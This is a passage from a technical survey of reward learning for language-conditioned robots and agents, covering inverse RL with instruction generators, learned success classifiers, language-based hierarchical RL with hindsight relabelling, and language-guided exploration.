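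Both the policy and the discriminator receive the instruction. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the words that matter at the robot's current position, such as "hallway" when it is in a hallway. The discriminator learns from correct and incorrect pairs of routes and instructions, and the policy learns by trial and error from the discriminator's reward. But g depends on the action as well as the state here, so the proof about transfer doesn't apply.

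This basic version barely improved on a cloned policy. The researchers thought that it had seen too few instructions, so they trained a generator that works in the opposite direction and writes an instruction for a given route. The generator also receives a random vector, which lets it describe the same route in several ways. They used it for three things:

- Expert relabelling writes two more instructions for each demonstrated route.
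- Hindsight relabelling takes a route that the learner has followed, writes an instruction that fits it, and shows the pair to the discriminator as a correct example.
- Hindsight sampling gives the policy these new instructions to practise on.

They also tested ordinary hindsight replay, which trains the policy on its old routes as if it had been following the new instructions. A robot counts as successful if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. On new instructions in the 61 training buildings, the averages over eight runs were:

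| Added to the basic version | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.9% |
| Expert relabelling | 45.0% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 42.7% |
| Hindsight sampling | 39.9% |
| Expert and hindsight relabelling | 50.4% |
| Hindsight relabelling and sampling | 50.3% |
| All three | 53.0% |
| Hindsight replay | 46.4% |
| Hindsight relabelling and hindsight replay | 10.1% |
| All three and hindsight replay | 52.1% |

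Hindsight relabelling did harm when used alone because the generator's sentences appeared only in correct examples. The discriminator learned to recognise their style and gave them high rewards, whatever the robot did. Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling fix this by making the robot attempt generated instructions, so these sentences also appear in incorrect examples.

Hindsight replay usually helps when rewards are sparse, but AIRL already gives a reward at every step. Its learned reward was inaccurate on unfamiliar instructions, and replay could not correct this because it gives new examples only to the policy. Combining AIRL with hindsight replay failed badly because the relabelling trained the policy on exactly those instructions for which the discriminator gave high rewards regardless of behaviour.

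The generator makes mistakes too. In one of the paper's examples, a person described walking through a bedroom into a bathroom, and the generated instruction left out the bedroom.

The last test used 11 buildings that were absent from training:

| Method | Training buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Fu's reward network, adapted to AIRL | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| Basic version | 44.9% | 30.8% |
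| With all three uses of the generator | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| With practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

The practice routes came from a policy that had learned to copy the demonstrated routes without seeing any instructions. This policy moved through the new buildings, and the generator described 15,000 of its routes. The robot then trained on these descriptions, without human instructions or demonstrations from those buildings. When the routes came from random wandering instead, the robot succeeded only 34.7% of the time.

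The 35.7% figure comes from a policy moved directly to new buildings, while practice updated both the policy and the reward, so the study doesn't show whether the reward alone transfers better. The cloned policy also didn't get the 15,000 new examples, which might have helped it too. Practice took another million steps, and the original training, which was the same length, had taken about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Unlike Fu's DQN, however, the resulting policy could follow any number of instructions in those buildings.

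### What demonstrations leave open

Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Demonstrations of the same goal in different environments help. If people press "right" in one building and "left" in another, a reward for pressing "right" can't explain both choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the agents follow the maximum-entropy model and their policies are known exactly. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three or more environments.

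Real demonstrations reveal a policy only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this can matter, using an example with one good state and one bad state. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, and in the second they have a tiny effect. Exact policies would reveal the true reward, but the opposite reward fits a limited number of demonstrations almost as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the opposite reward tends to leave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward transfers to any environment if the demonstrations come from environments that differ enough. With a single demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

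Training one reward on dozens of houses, as Fu's group did, should rule out many accidental explanations in the same way, but not all. If every cup in the training houses is in a kitchen, demonstrations of "go to the cup" also fit a reward for being in a kitchen. Language helps because other demonstrations come with the command "go to the kitchen", and some of those end far from any cup. A network that starts with no knowledge of English still has to learn the difference between the two commands from examples.

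A large language model can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward, because it has already been trained on language. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, trained a robot arm to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers. Given the command "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the numbers that matter, such as the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. During training, the program randomly changes the other numbers and penalises the reward network if its output changes. A version of Fu's method, which used the command only as an input, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well.

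Commands can be ambiguous as well. If somebody says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It interpreted the command correctly 76.4% of the time in tests where only one preference mattered. Demonstrations and commands can therefore each clarify the other, but a wrong interpretation directs the reward network to the wrong part of the state.

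*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot can't tell from demonstrations whether a feature, such as distance to a laptop, is unimportant or the person just didn't think to show it. The proposed robot identifies such features, explains which one it is unsure about, and asks for another demonstration. People gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than when they only watched the robot move.

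## Can a trained judge of success supply the reward?

A success classifier estimates the probability D(c, s) that a state s fulfils an instruction c, and the agent gets a reward when this probability is high enough. This is a simpler task than IRL, which has to account for every step a demonstrator took. To train the classifier, researchers need pictures of finished tasks, but no record of how anyone did them.

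A classifier trained to judge success usually needs examples of failure as well as success, and the failures are harder to choose. If every failure shows an empty table, the classifier can learn to label any picture with blocks in it a success.

### Using the agent's own states as failures

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, took the failures from the agent itself. Their method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains the classifier and the policy at the same time. Half of each batch for the classifier consists of instructions paired with goal states from a fixed collection. The other half consists of states the agent has reached, paired with the instructions it was following, and the program labels all of these as failures. The classifier minimises

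L = −(average of log D(c, g) over goal states g) − (average of log(1 − D(c, s)) over the agent's states s)

The agent receives a fixed reward at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5. AGILE resembles GAIL, but its classifier takes states but not actions as input, so it learns which states satisfy an instruction, not how to reach them.

The labels are nearly all correct at first, when the agent is hopeless. Once it improves, many of its "failures" are really successes. The loss is lowest when D = p/(p + q), where p is a state's share of the goal examples for an instruction and q is its share of the agent's states. Suppose one correct arrangement of blocks makes up 1% of the goal examples:

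| Share of the agent's states | Best value of D | Reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.33 | No |
| 4% | 0.20 | No |

The agent therefore stops earning the reward because it has produced the right result too often, and its policy gets worse.

To correct this, the program ranks the agent's states by D, discards the top 75%, and uses only the rest as failures. If 60 of 100 states are successes and the classifier ranks them highest, the program discards all 60, along with 15 real failures. If 90 are successes, 15 of them remain among the 25 states used as failures. The best percentage depends on the task. In these experiments an episode lasted 30 steps, so an agent that reached the goal after 9 steps and stayed there would spend 70% of its time in goal states. Discarding too many states removes the failures that look most like successes, and the classifier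 could learn the most from those.

### Blocks on a grid

The agent acted on a 5-by-5 grid, where it could pick up and drop coloured blocks. The first task had 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote them in a formal notation, and the program used the notation's structure to assemble each network from small modules, one for each term such as "red" or "circle". They also programmed the true reward for comparison.

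AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. It learned faster than an agent trained with the same algorithm, A3C, on the true reward. The agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9% when it also practised predicting whether a reward was about to arrive. A version of AGILE with a recurrent encoder, which read the instruction as a plain sequence, reached 97.5%. AGILE's agent did as well on a held-out tenth of the instructions as on the rest. It needed about 8,000 goal examples to succeed more than half the time and 130,000 for the best results.

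Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that AGILE's learned reward beat the true one partly because of the classifier's early mistakes. The classifier's false positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million of 500 million training steps, so rewards were easy to earn at first and harder to earn later. False positives had slowed agents down in Montezuma's Revenge, but those reward models never changed. AGILE keeps training its classifier to label the states the agent exploits as failures, which probably explains why false positives did less harm in AGILE.

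The correction for mislabelled successes also mattered. With fewer states discarded, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. With 75% discarded, performance stayed stable.

In the second task, the agent had to arrange four blocks into shapes such as a line, a circle or a "snake". About 390 million states fulfilled one of the 36 instructions, and the classifier trained on 100,000 of them. Nobody wrote a reward function, so the researchers judged 200 final states by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. Its success rate was 92% when only the four blocks were present, but 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

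The researchers had trained ten pairs of classifier and policy and kept the pair whose policy collected the most learned reward. This is risky because a policy that exploits the classifier's mistakes also collects a lot of reward. The failures here did not seem to come from such exploitation, though, since the agent usually started on the right shape and got stuck behind the other blocks.

### Keeping the reward and retraining the policy

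If the classifier has learned only what an instruction means, it should still work when the agent has to act differently. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made red squares impossible to move. An agent told to put a red square next to a blue circle had to bring the circle to the square. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the classifier and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised success to 69.3%.

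The classifier was still useful, but the agent recovered only 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost. Nearly all the instructions were still possible, so the policy may have been slow to unlearn its old behavior, or the frozen classifier may have misclassified some of the new situations.

### Failures from the same video

A camera image is much messier than a grid, and a classifier can easily learn the wrong cue from it. For *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) recorded people who wore a camera and a microphone and described what they were doing, as in "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". The detector finds the two objects and scores how well the objects' positions fit the words for the relation, such as "in" or "behind". In training, the last frames of a demonstration have to score higher than the first frames. Both show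 the same objects, so the detector has to use their arrangement to tell the frames apart.

With just 14 demonstration videos, accuracy on simulated images rose from 51% to 92%. A detector trained with random photographs as its examples of failure scored 50%, no better than guessing.

Tung and colleagues then trained a simulated arm to put objects into containers. With familiar objects, a policy that received the objects' positions succeeded in 88% of trials when trained on the learned reward and 96% when trained on the true one. With new objects, those rates fell to 50% and 78%. A policy that received the whole image did worse overall, but with new objects it succeeded more often when trained on the learned reward (40%) than on the true one (27%). A yes-or-no reward alone was too sparse for tasks longer than two steps. The program therefore tried many arrangements of the objects in a simulator,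 took the one the detector scored highest, and rewarded the arm for getting closer to it.

### Labels for data that a robot already had

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) starts from 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm at a desk. Another project had produced them while training the arm by reinforcement learning, so many showed clumsy or pointless movements. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched each recording and wrote a command that described what the robot had achieved. If it reached for a marker and missed, they were supposed to write "reach to the marker" and not "pick up the marker", so that a failed attempt at one task became a good example of another. About 1,600 recordings remained after the researchers removed those in which the robot did nothing recognisable.

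The LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) classifier compares the current image with the image from the start and estimates whether the change fulfils the command. It can therefore judge "move right", which depends on where the robot began, but not "close the drawer slowly", which depends on what happened in between. Some training examples of failure pair a command with a recording of something else. Others use the right recording but swap its first and last images, so a drawer that opened appears to close, which counts as a failure at "open the drawer". To create more examples of success, the researchers paired any image from the first quarter of a recording with any image from its last quarter.

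To act, the robot samples many series of movements, predicts the resulting images with a learned video model, and performs the series whose predicted result scores highest. It tried each command ten times:

| Command | Full method | Without swapped images | Without extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the left drawer" | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| "Open the right drawer" | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| "Move the stapler" | 50% | 0% | 70% |
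| "Reach the marker" | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| "Reach the cabinet" | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 32% |

Without the swapped images, the robot could still reach for objects but rarely changed anything. The classifier had presumably learned to check which objects the images showed instead of what had happened to them. Leaving in the recordings that workers couldn't interpret lowered the average to 26%. The standards for success were fairly lenient, because the drawers started slightly open and any movement of the stapler counted.

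In a simulation with 50,000 recordings of random movements, LOReL succeeded 56% of the time and beat a policy that copied the recorded actions by more than 25%. Copying random actions works badly, but a classifier can still learn from their results. LOReL encoded commands with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and succeeded 46% of the time when volunteers reworded the commands ("Spin nozzle left"). With an encoder trained from scratch, it succeeded 40% of the time on the original commands and 21% on the reworded ones.

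### Videos of people

*Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020) built its reward from videos of people, without any robot recordings. The researchers trained a classifier on a large collection of human activity videos and rewarded a simulated arm according to how much it appeared to be performing the requested action. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each task, then trained a single policy to imitate all of them from the instruction and an image of the scene. This policy could carry out a large percentage of the 78 tasks.

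*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021) points out that Concept2Robot's classifier chose among 174 human actions and was trained without any robot videos. That paper's own reward was trained on human videos and a small amount of robot data, and it worked significantly better. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) added videos of robots failing. On Concept2Robot's simulated tasks, its success rates were 20% to 46% higher than the original classifier's when the researchers changed the visual arrangement. It also often matched or beat a hand-written yes-or-no reward, probably because its graded scores gave some credit to near misses.

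### Can the instruction be recovered from the path?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, judged whole paths and used no examples of failure. They worked with Room-to-Room, the collection of routes through photographed buildings that Zhou and Small later used. Their critic is a network that reads a path and predicts the words of its instruction. The reward is the probability it gives to the actual instruction, adjusted for length:

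R = p(instruction | path)

If the agent walks down a hallway and stops by a toilet, an instruction that mentions both is fairly probable. If the agent reaches the same toilet through the kitchen, it gets a lower score, although a reward for arriving would treat both routes the same.

The researchers trained the critic on human routes, froze it, and added its score to a true reward for getting closer to the target and stopping within 3 metres. In buildings new to the agent, it succeeded 42.5% of the time with both rewards, 40.6% without the critic, and 37.7% with imitation alone. In familiar buildings, the critic made almost no difference.

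A high score did not guarantee success. One agent followed its instruction correctly until the end, then failed to recognise the laundry room and stopped 5.5 metres from the target. It scored 0.54, while an agent that completed another instruction perfectly scored 0.53. Only two of the 21 words in the failed instruction named the laundry room, so missing it lowered the score only slightly.

### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

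A classifier can be accurate on its test data and still be a poor reward, because an agent searches for high scores. LOReL's real robot considered 144 series of movements before each block of five steps, or 864 in an episode. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in 1,000 predicted results, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in an episode would be 58%. The robot performs whichever series scores highest, so a rare error can easily determine what it does. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by taking the agent further from the situations in the training data.

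AGILE has the most direct defence against wrongly rewarding a state, because such a state soon appears among the failures used to train the classifier. The classifier reached 99.5% accuracy on the grid, so the defence worked there. Freezing the classifier removes this defence, as in the test with the red squares.

Wang and colleagues relied on the true reward to keep the agent heading for the target, so their main experiment doesn't show what would happen if the agent trained on the critic alone. In another experiment, they used only the critic. The agent tried each instruction several times in new buildings, the critic picked the best path, and the agent learned to imitate it. Success on the test set rose from 43.1% to 60.5%. The agent had practised on the test instructions themselves, though without being told where the targets were. Choosing among a few sensible paths also gives an agent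 far less opportunity to exploit the critic's errors than searching freely for the highest score.

Nair and colleagues couldn't add new examples of failure, because LOReL learned only from old recordings. They tried to make the classifier harder to mislead by swapping the first and last images, slightly shifting and recolouring images, and adding noise to the encoded commands. Swapping the images clearly helped on the real robot. The remaining third of attempts failed, and the experiment can't show how much the classifier, the predicted images and the search each contributed.

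Tung's detector also stayed fixed during training. But the arm had only four possible movements and five steps per attempt, which left little room for strange solutions.

### Success classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models often estimate progress instead of classifying attempts as successes or failures. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give rising scores over the course of a successful video, and used failed attempts as additional negative examples. They added this learned reward to a true signal of success, so an agent could not do well by exploiting the learned part alone. They compared their reward with LOReL's classifier on six simulated tasks absent from the training data. On the four harder tasks, agents succeeded 79% of the time with the new reward, 60% with LOReL's and 42% with only the true signal. On the two easy tasks,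 the new reward and LOReL's performed practically equally, at 58% and 57%.

*PROGRESSOR* (2025) returns to AGILE's idea. It learns from expert videos to estimate progress, then keeps adjusting the estimate while the agent trains, lowering it for unfamiliar states the agent reaches.

By 2026, general-purpose vision-language models had taken over much of the judging. In tests by Liang's group, the best of them were good enough to pick successful attempts out of recordings, but not yet reliable enough for reward shaping. Wang's critic also got its largest gain from picking successful attempts out of recordings.

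## How do verbal instructions divide a long task into steps?

A reward for finishing a task is little help to an agent that never finishes it. Suppose a robot needs 50 well-chosen pushes to arrange five balls. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy chooses an instruction based on the scene, such as "put the red ball to the right of the purple ball", and a low-level policy chooses the pushes. If each instruction covers five pushes, the high-level policy has to make ten good choices instead of 50. People had designed the levels and subgoals for Cleanup World by hand, but in most of the systems below, agents learned at least the low-level behaviour by trial and error.

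### Symbols before sentences

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) named the steps of each task in a sketch, a short list of symbols. In their crafting game, modelled on Minecraft, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both began with "get wood". This was an arbitrary label to the agent, which earned a reward only for finishing the whole task, not for getting wood.

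Each symbol had its own small network, which controlled the agent until the network chose a special "stop" action. The next symbol's network then took over. Every task that listed "get wood" used the same network for that step, so training favoured behaviour that was useful in all of those tasks. The agent practised tasks with short sketches first because it almost never completed those with the longest sketches by chance.

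An agent with a separate, reusable part for each step completed 89% of the training tasks. On two new tasks, it completed 77% of attempts when given their sketches, which list the steps as symbols, and 76% when it had to learn the right order of the symbols itself. A single network that received the complete sketch as input completed only 49% in training and 1% on the new tasks. The list of steps was therefore not enough without the separate parts.

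### Sentences as instructions

Using a separate network for each symbol becomes impractical when there are thousands of instructions. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) instead trained one low-level policy that takes sentences as input. They called the method HAL (Hierarchical Abstraction with Language).

HAL's simulated world contains five coloured balls, and each action pushes one of them in one of eight directions. The low-level policy gets a reward of 1 when a push satisfies an instruction that wasn't already satisfied, and 0 otherwise. After this training, the high-level policy learns to choose from 80 instructions, each of which the low-level policy follows for five pushes. In the arrangement task, the high-level policy is rewarded only when ten constraints are met at once, such as having the green ball in front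 of the blue one. Only six of the ten are different, because some repeat others in different words.

The simulator stored the balls' exact coordinates and recorded which balls were neighbours in each direction, and every sentence came with a small program that looked up whether it was true. Even when the policies saw only images, the reward came from these coordinates. A robot at a real table would instead need a trained model to judge success, and that model would make errors.

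HAL learned all three of its main tasks: arranging the balls, ordering them by colour and sorting them around a central ball. A Q-learner without a hierarchy learned two of them when given coordinates and none when given images. Two other hierarchical methods learned none, but they didn't have HAL's sentences or the rewards for making them true, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) describes a fairer test on other tasks, in which the agent without a hierarchy had access to the same data. That agent learned only the easier tasks, while the hierarchical agent also learned the harder ones.

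### Learning from a failed attempt

An untrained low-level policy rarely makes the requested sentence true, so it faces the same problem of sparse rewards. Hindsight relabelling gets around this by pretending that the agent had received a different instruction. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, give the example of an agent in a 3D game that is told to go to the armor and reaches a blue torch instead. Suppose this took three steps. The program stores the attempt twice:

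| Action | Reward for "Go to the armor" | Reward for "Go to the blue torch" |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 |
| Move forward | 0 | 0 |
| Move forward | 0 | 1 |

The first copy contains no success. From the second, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent learns that these three steps are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 when the instruction is to go to the blue torch. Q-learning can use this copy because it can learn about one instruction from actions taken while following another. The same network handles all instructions, so what it learns about approaching torches can also help the agent approach the armor.

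In the original version of hindsight relabelling, goals were states or parts of states, such as an object's position, so the program could use the position the object reached as the new goal. When goals are given in language, something has to describe the result in words. HAL's simulator listed the sentences that had become true. In ACTRCE, the description came from a "teacher", a program with access to the game's internal state, although a person could do the same job. Without relabelling, HAL's low-level policy learned far less.

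ACTRCE's agent succeeded 80% of the time at going to one of seven objects, and 97% of the time at visiting two objects named in one instruction, in a test with five objects that were all in view at the start. Without relabelling, the success rates were 8% and 12%. With one object per instruction, the agent learned about as well when the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training. Naming undesirable results also helped. In a grid with six pools of lava, the agent succeeded 63% of the time if the teacher named only desirable results, and about 80% if the teacher also described falling into lava as a success at "reach red lava", presumably because the agent learned to steer from both kinds of result.

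*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) removes the need for a teacher. Whenever the agent succeeds, it stores the final state with the instruction it fulfilled. A second network learns from these pairs to produce an instruction for any final state, and its instructions are then used to relabel the agent's failed attempts. The agent's task is to fetch one of ten objects described by size, shade, colour and type, as in "Fetch a tiny light blue ball".

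Relabelling began after 1,000 successes, when the naming network named about 20% of results correctly. Better names led to more successes, which gave the network more examples to learn from, and its accuracy reached 78%. The agent eventually fetched the right object about 40% of the time, nearly as often as with a perfect teacher. Without relabelling, it did so only about 10% of the time.

Relabelling worked with such inaccurate names because the errors varied. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues replaced each of the four attributes in a perfect teacher's descriptions with a wrong one half the time. Only about 6% of the descriptions were then completely right, but the agent still did 80% as well as with correct ones. Over many episodes, "blue" still occurred with blue objects more often than with others.

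HIGhER still needs a correct reward to identify the successes in its training data. It also needs early successes, which might never come in a longer task. And it can't label a result as "not the red ball" or "the red ball or the blue key", because a single final state doesn't show which alternatives the instruction allowed.

Current systems can use pretrained models to describe what an attempt achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to relabel a robot's failed attempts with instructions that matched what it had done. For a robot that couldn't yet close a microwave, the model produced instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open". It could also answer that the robot had achieved nothing. A second query checked the new instruction against each attempt and could return "unsure". Removing any of these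 options reduced the benefit. On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same learning algorithm without relabelling. *AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to failed runs of language-model agents, and accepts a new goal only if two separate model judges are confident that the run achieved it.

### A bonus for steps that matter

HAL assumes that a series of known instructions can complete the whole task. But "go to the red ball" is only part of "put the red ball next to the green key", because the agent also has to pick up the ball and put it down. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) therefore uses a single policy that chooses every action, and gives it a bonus for completing simple instructions along the way.

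ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction) has two classifiers. The first detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, and learns beforehand from examples of completed and uncompleted instructions. The second predicts which simple instructions are relevant to the main task, and learns while the agent practises. At first it classifies them all as relevant. After each success, the program lists the simple instructions the agent completed and keeps only those that are also in its list from earlier successes at the same task. If the agent went to the red ball and a yellow box in one successful attempt, and to the red ball and a grey key in another, only "go to the red ball" remains. The second classifier learns from these lists, so it can also predict which instructions are relevant to tasks the agent has not yet completed.

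Each simple instruction pays a bonus λ at most once per episode, so the agent can't collect it by going back and forth. When the agent completes the main task, the program takes all the bonuses back. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 at step 2, and it finishes at step 4 for a reward of 1. The program subtracts 0.1/0.9² = 0.123 from the final reward, and the discounted total is

0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.123) = 0.656 = 0.9⁴

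which is exactly what the agent would have earned without a bonus. Failed attempts keep their bonuses. Taking these back as well would also protect the best policy, but all failures would then have the same total again, and the agent would learn less from them. Instead, λ has to be small enough that no failure can earn more than a success:

λ < γᴴ r_H / n

Here H is the time limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and n is the number of simple instructions. In the one-room version of the task, this limits the bonus to about 0.015, while a quick success earns a reward of almost 20. Larger bonuses can speed up learning, but justifying them requires knowing more, such as how soon a good agent finishes.

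The proof assumes that an agent that acts well always succeeds. If success depends partly on luck, the bonuses an agent keeps after failing can change which policy is best. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time and collects 0.05 in bonuses when it fails averages 0.525, which is more than the 0.52 average of a policy that succeeds 52% of the time and collects no bonuses.

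Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with PPO and LEARN on six tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with template instructions, using three runs per method. ELLA learned faster on four of them, including one where the agent had to find the right key before it could open a door. It made no difference on a mixed set of tasks where going to an object was usually most of what the agent had to do, and it helped only marginally on the sixth task, which had more than a million possible instructions. The researchers attributed the small gain to the relevance classifier, since the agent seldom saw the same instruction twice and the lists stayed long. But replacing the classifier with perfect information didn't help on that task, so it must have been hard for other reasons.

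ELLA depended more on the classifier that detects completed instructions. This classifier was normally trained on 15,000 examples and was 99% accurate. ELLA worked as well with 2,000 examples but did worse with 500. With 100, the classifier's accuracy fell to 66% and the agent failed to learn.

### Does the code have to be language?

Language is compositional, which means that it builds new meanings from reusable parts. To find out whether this matters, several groups replaced sentences with a one-hot code, which gives every instruction its own unrelated number. "Go to the red torch" might be 17 and "go to the blue torch" 42, so nothing in the code shows that both involve torches. Chan and colleagues used relabelling with every code and got these success rates:

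| Code for the instruction | One object | Two objects | New pairs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 80% | 24% | Not possible |
| Sentence, encoder trained from scratch | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| Sentence, pretrained encoder | 80% | 88% | 62% |

When there are few instructions, the agent can learn each one separately, so language adds nothing. Pairing the objects creates many more instructions, so the agent has to reuse what it has learned about each object.

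Jiang and colleagues also found that the one-hot code worked at least as well as sentences when there were few instructions, and got worse as the number grew. However, they increased the number by giving each of 600 instructions up to 20 different codes. A designer who knew that the codes were equivalent could avoid this duplication. An agent given a bag-of-words code learned faster at first but levelled off well below one given full sentences, because the code discards word order.

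They also compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which a network could recover every word. This code contained the same information, but not in separate parts. In one test, the agents trained only on instructions without "red" in the first half, then received only instructions with "red" there. These are the average numbers of instructions completed per episode:

| Code | Random split, training | Random split, new | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, new |
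|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Compressed sentence | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Random actions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The agent that read sentences kept 40% of its performance on the "red" instructions, and the agent that read the compressed code kept 10%. The word "red" was not new, since it had appeared in the second half of training sentences. The compressed code was much harder to learn from in the first place, so the test shows that this code was bad but doesn't show that every alternative to language is.

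*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of encoding instructions, using 76,000 that people had written for each other in a strategy game. The agents learned by imitating the players, not from reward. An agent without instructions won 41.2% of games against a copy of itself, with many draws. Against the same opponent, agents with instructions won 49.6% with a one-hot code, 54.2% with a bag of words and 57.9% with full sentences. About half the gain from full sentences therefore came from having instructions at all, and the rest came from shared words and word order.

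None of these experiments included the most informative alternative, a code with one slot for colour, one for shape and one for the relation between objects. The template sentences in HAL and ACTRCE are already close to such a code. HAL's high-level policy didn't even use the structure of language, because it picked sentences from a numbered list. When Jiang and colleagues tried HAL on the crafting game, they used a separate network for each step and no sentences, and still learned faster than policy sketches. (HAL received a reward for each completed step there, and the sketches did not.)

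The evidence supports using a code with reusable parts and a network that can reuse them, but it doesn't show that the code has to be English. Even using sentences doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle new combinations. *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (2022) reports that using instructions as an intermediate step brought no meaningful improvement on a test of new combinations.

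Natural language has practical advantages over an invented code. *Learning with Latent Language* (2017) argues that natural language can express more than formal languages and is easier to obtain. A pretrained encoder can also recognise words that never appeared in the agent's training. When Chan and colleagues replaced a word in each instruction with a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red", their agent still succeeded 66% of the time.

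Robot designers now use language alongside other ways to specify a step. *Physical AI* (2026) describes π0.5, a robot model that first produces a step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the high-level part of such a system may instead pass down a path drawn on the camera image, a picture of the desired result, or a motion command.

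## How do descriptions in words guide exploration?

ELLA gave an agent bonuses for completing simple instructions that seemed relevant to the task it was given. Language can also help an agent that has no instruction, which can use descriptions such as "you see here a wand" to judge whether it has found something new.

Intrinsic reward, which an agent gives itself, is usually a reward for novelty. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. In one, the agent counts its visits to each state and earns less for states it has visited often. In the other, called curiosity, the agent predicts what it will observe after each action and earns more the worse its prediction was. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without the game's score. With one choice of image features, the agents still outscored random play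 in 75% of Atari games.

### Differences that don't matter

The standard problem case is a television showing static. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and a TV in cell 1 shows a new random pattern at every step. If the robot counts camera images, it has never seen any of them before. But as Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, a person would probably caption them all "a TV with no signal". Counting captions makes the TV boring quite quickly:

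| What the robot counts | Bonus at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 100 | Total for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Captions | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 18.6 |

The first sight of a green door pays 1 either way, so a robot that counts captions soon does better by leaving.

Agents do get stuck like this. In a test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with the RND novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy TV as a goal-pursuing agent did. The effect on task success was milder, with a drop of about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the goal-pursuing agent.

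Less obvious details can cause the same problem. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, tested agents in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. MiniHack's observations include a step counter, so every observation in an episode is new. As a result, a method that rewards only observations that are new in the current episode failed completely.

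A description can also leave out too much. Burda and colleagues wanted features to be compact, leaving out irrelevant details, but also sufficient, keeping all the important ones. If two green rooms have the same caption, the robot earns little reward for finding the second one, even if the key is there.

### Inventing goals from known words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that chooses its own goals and gets no reward from the environment. It moves a hand around a two-dimensional world with three objects in each scene, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, cactuses and sofas. The agent can grasp objects, and it can make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants by bringing them only water.

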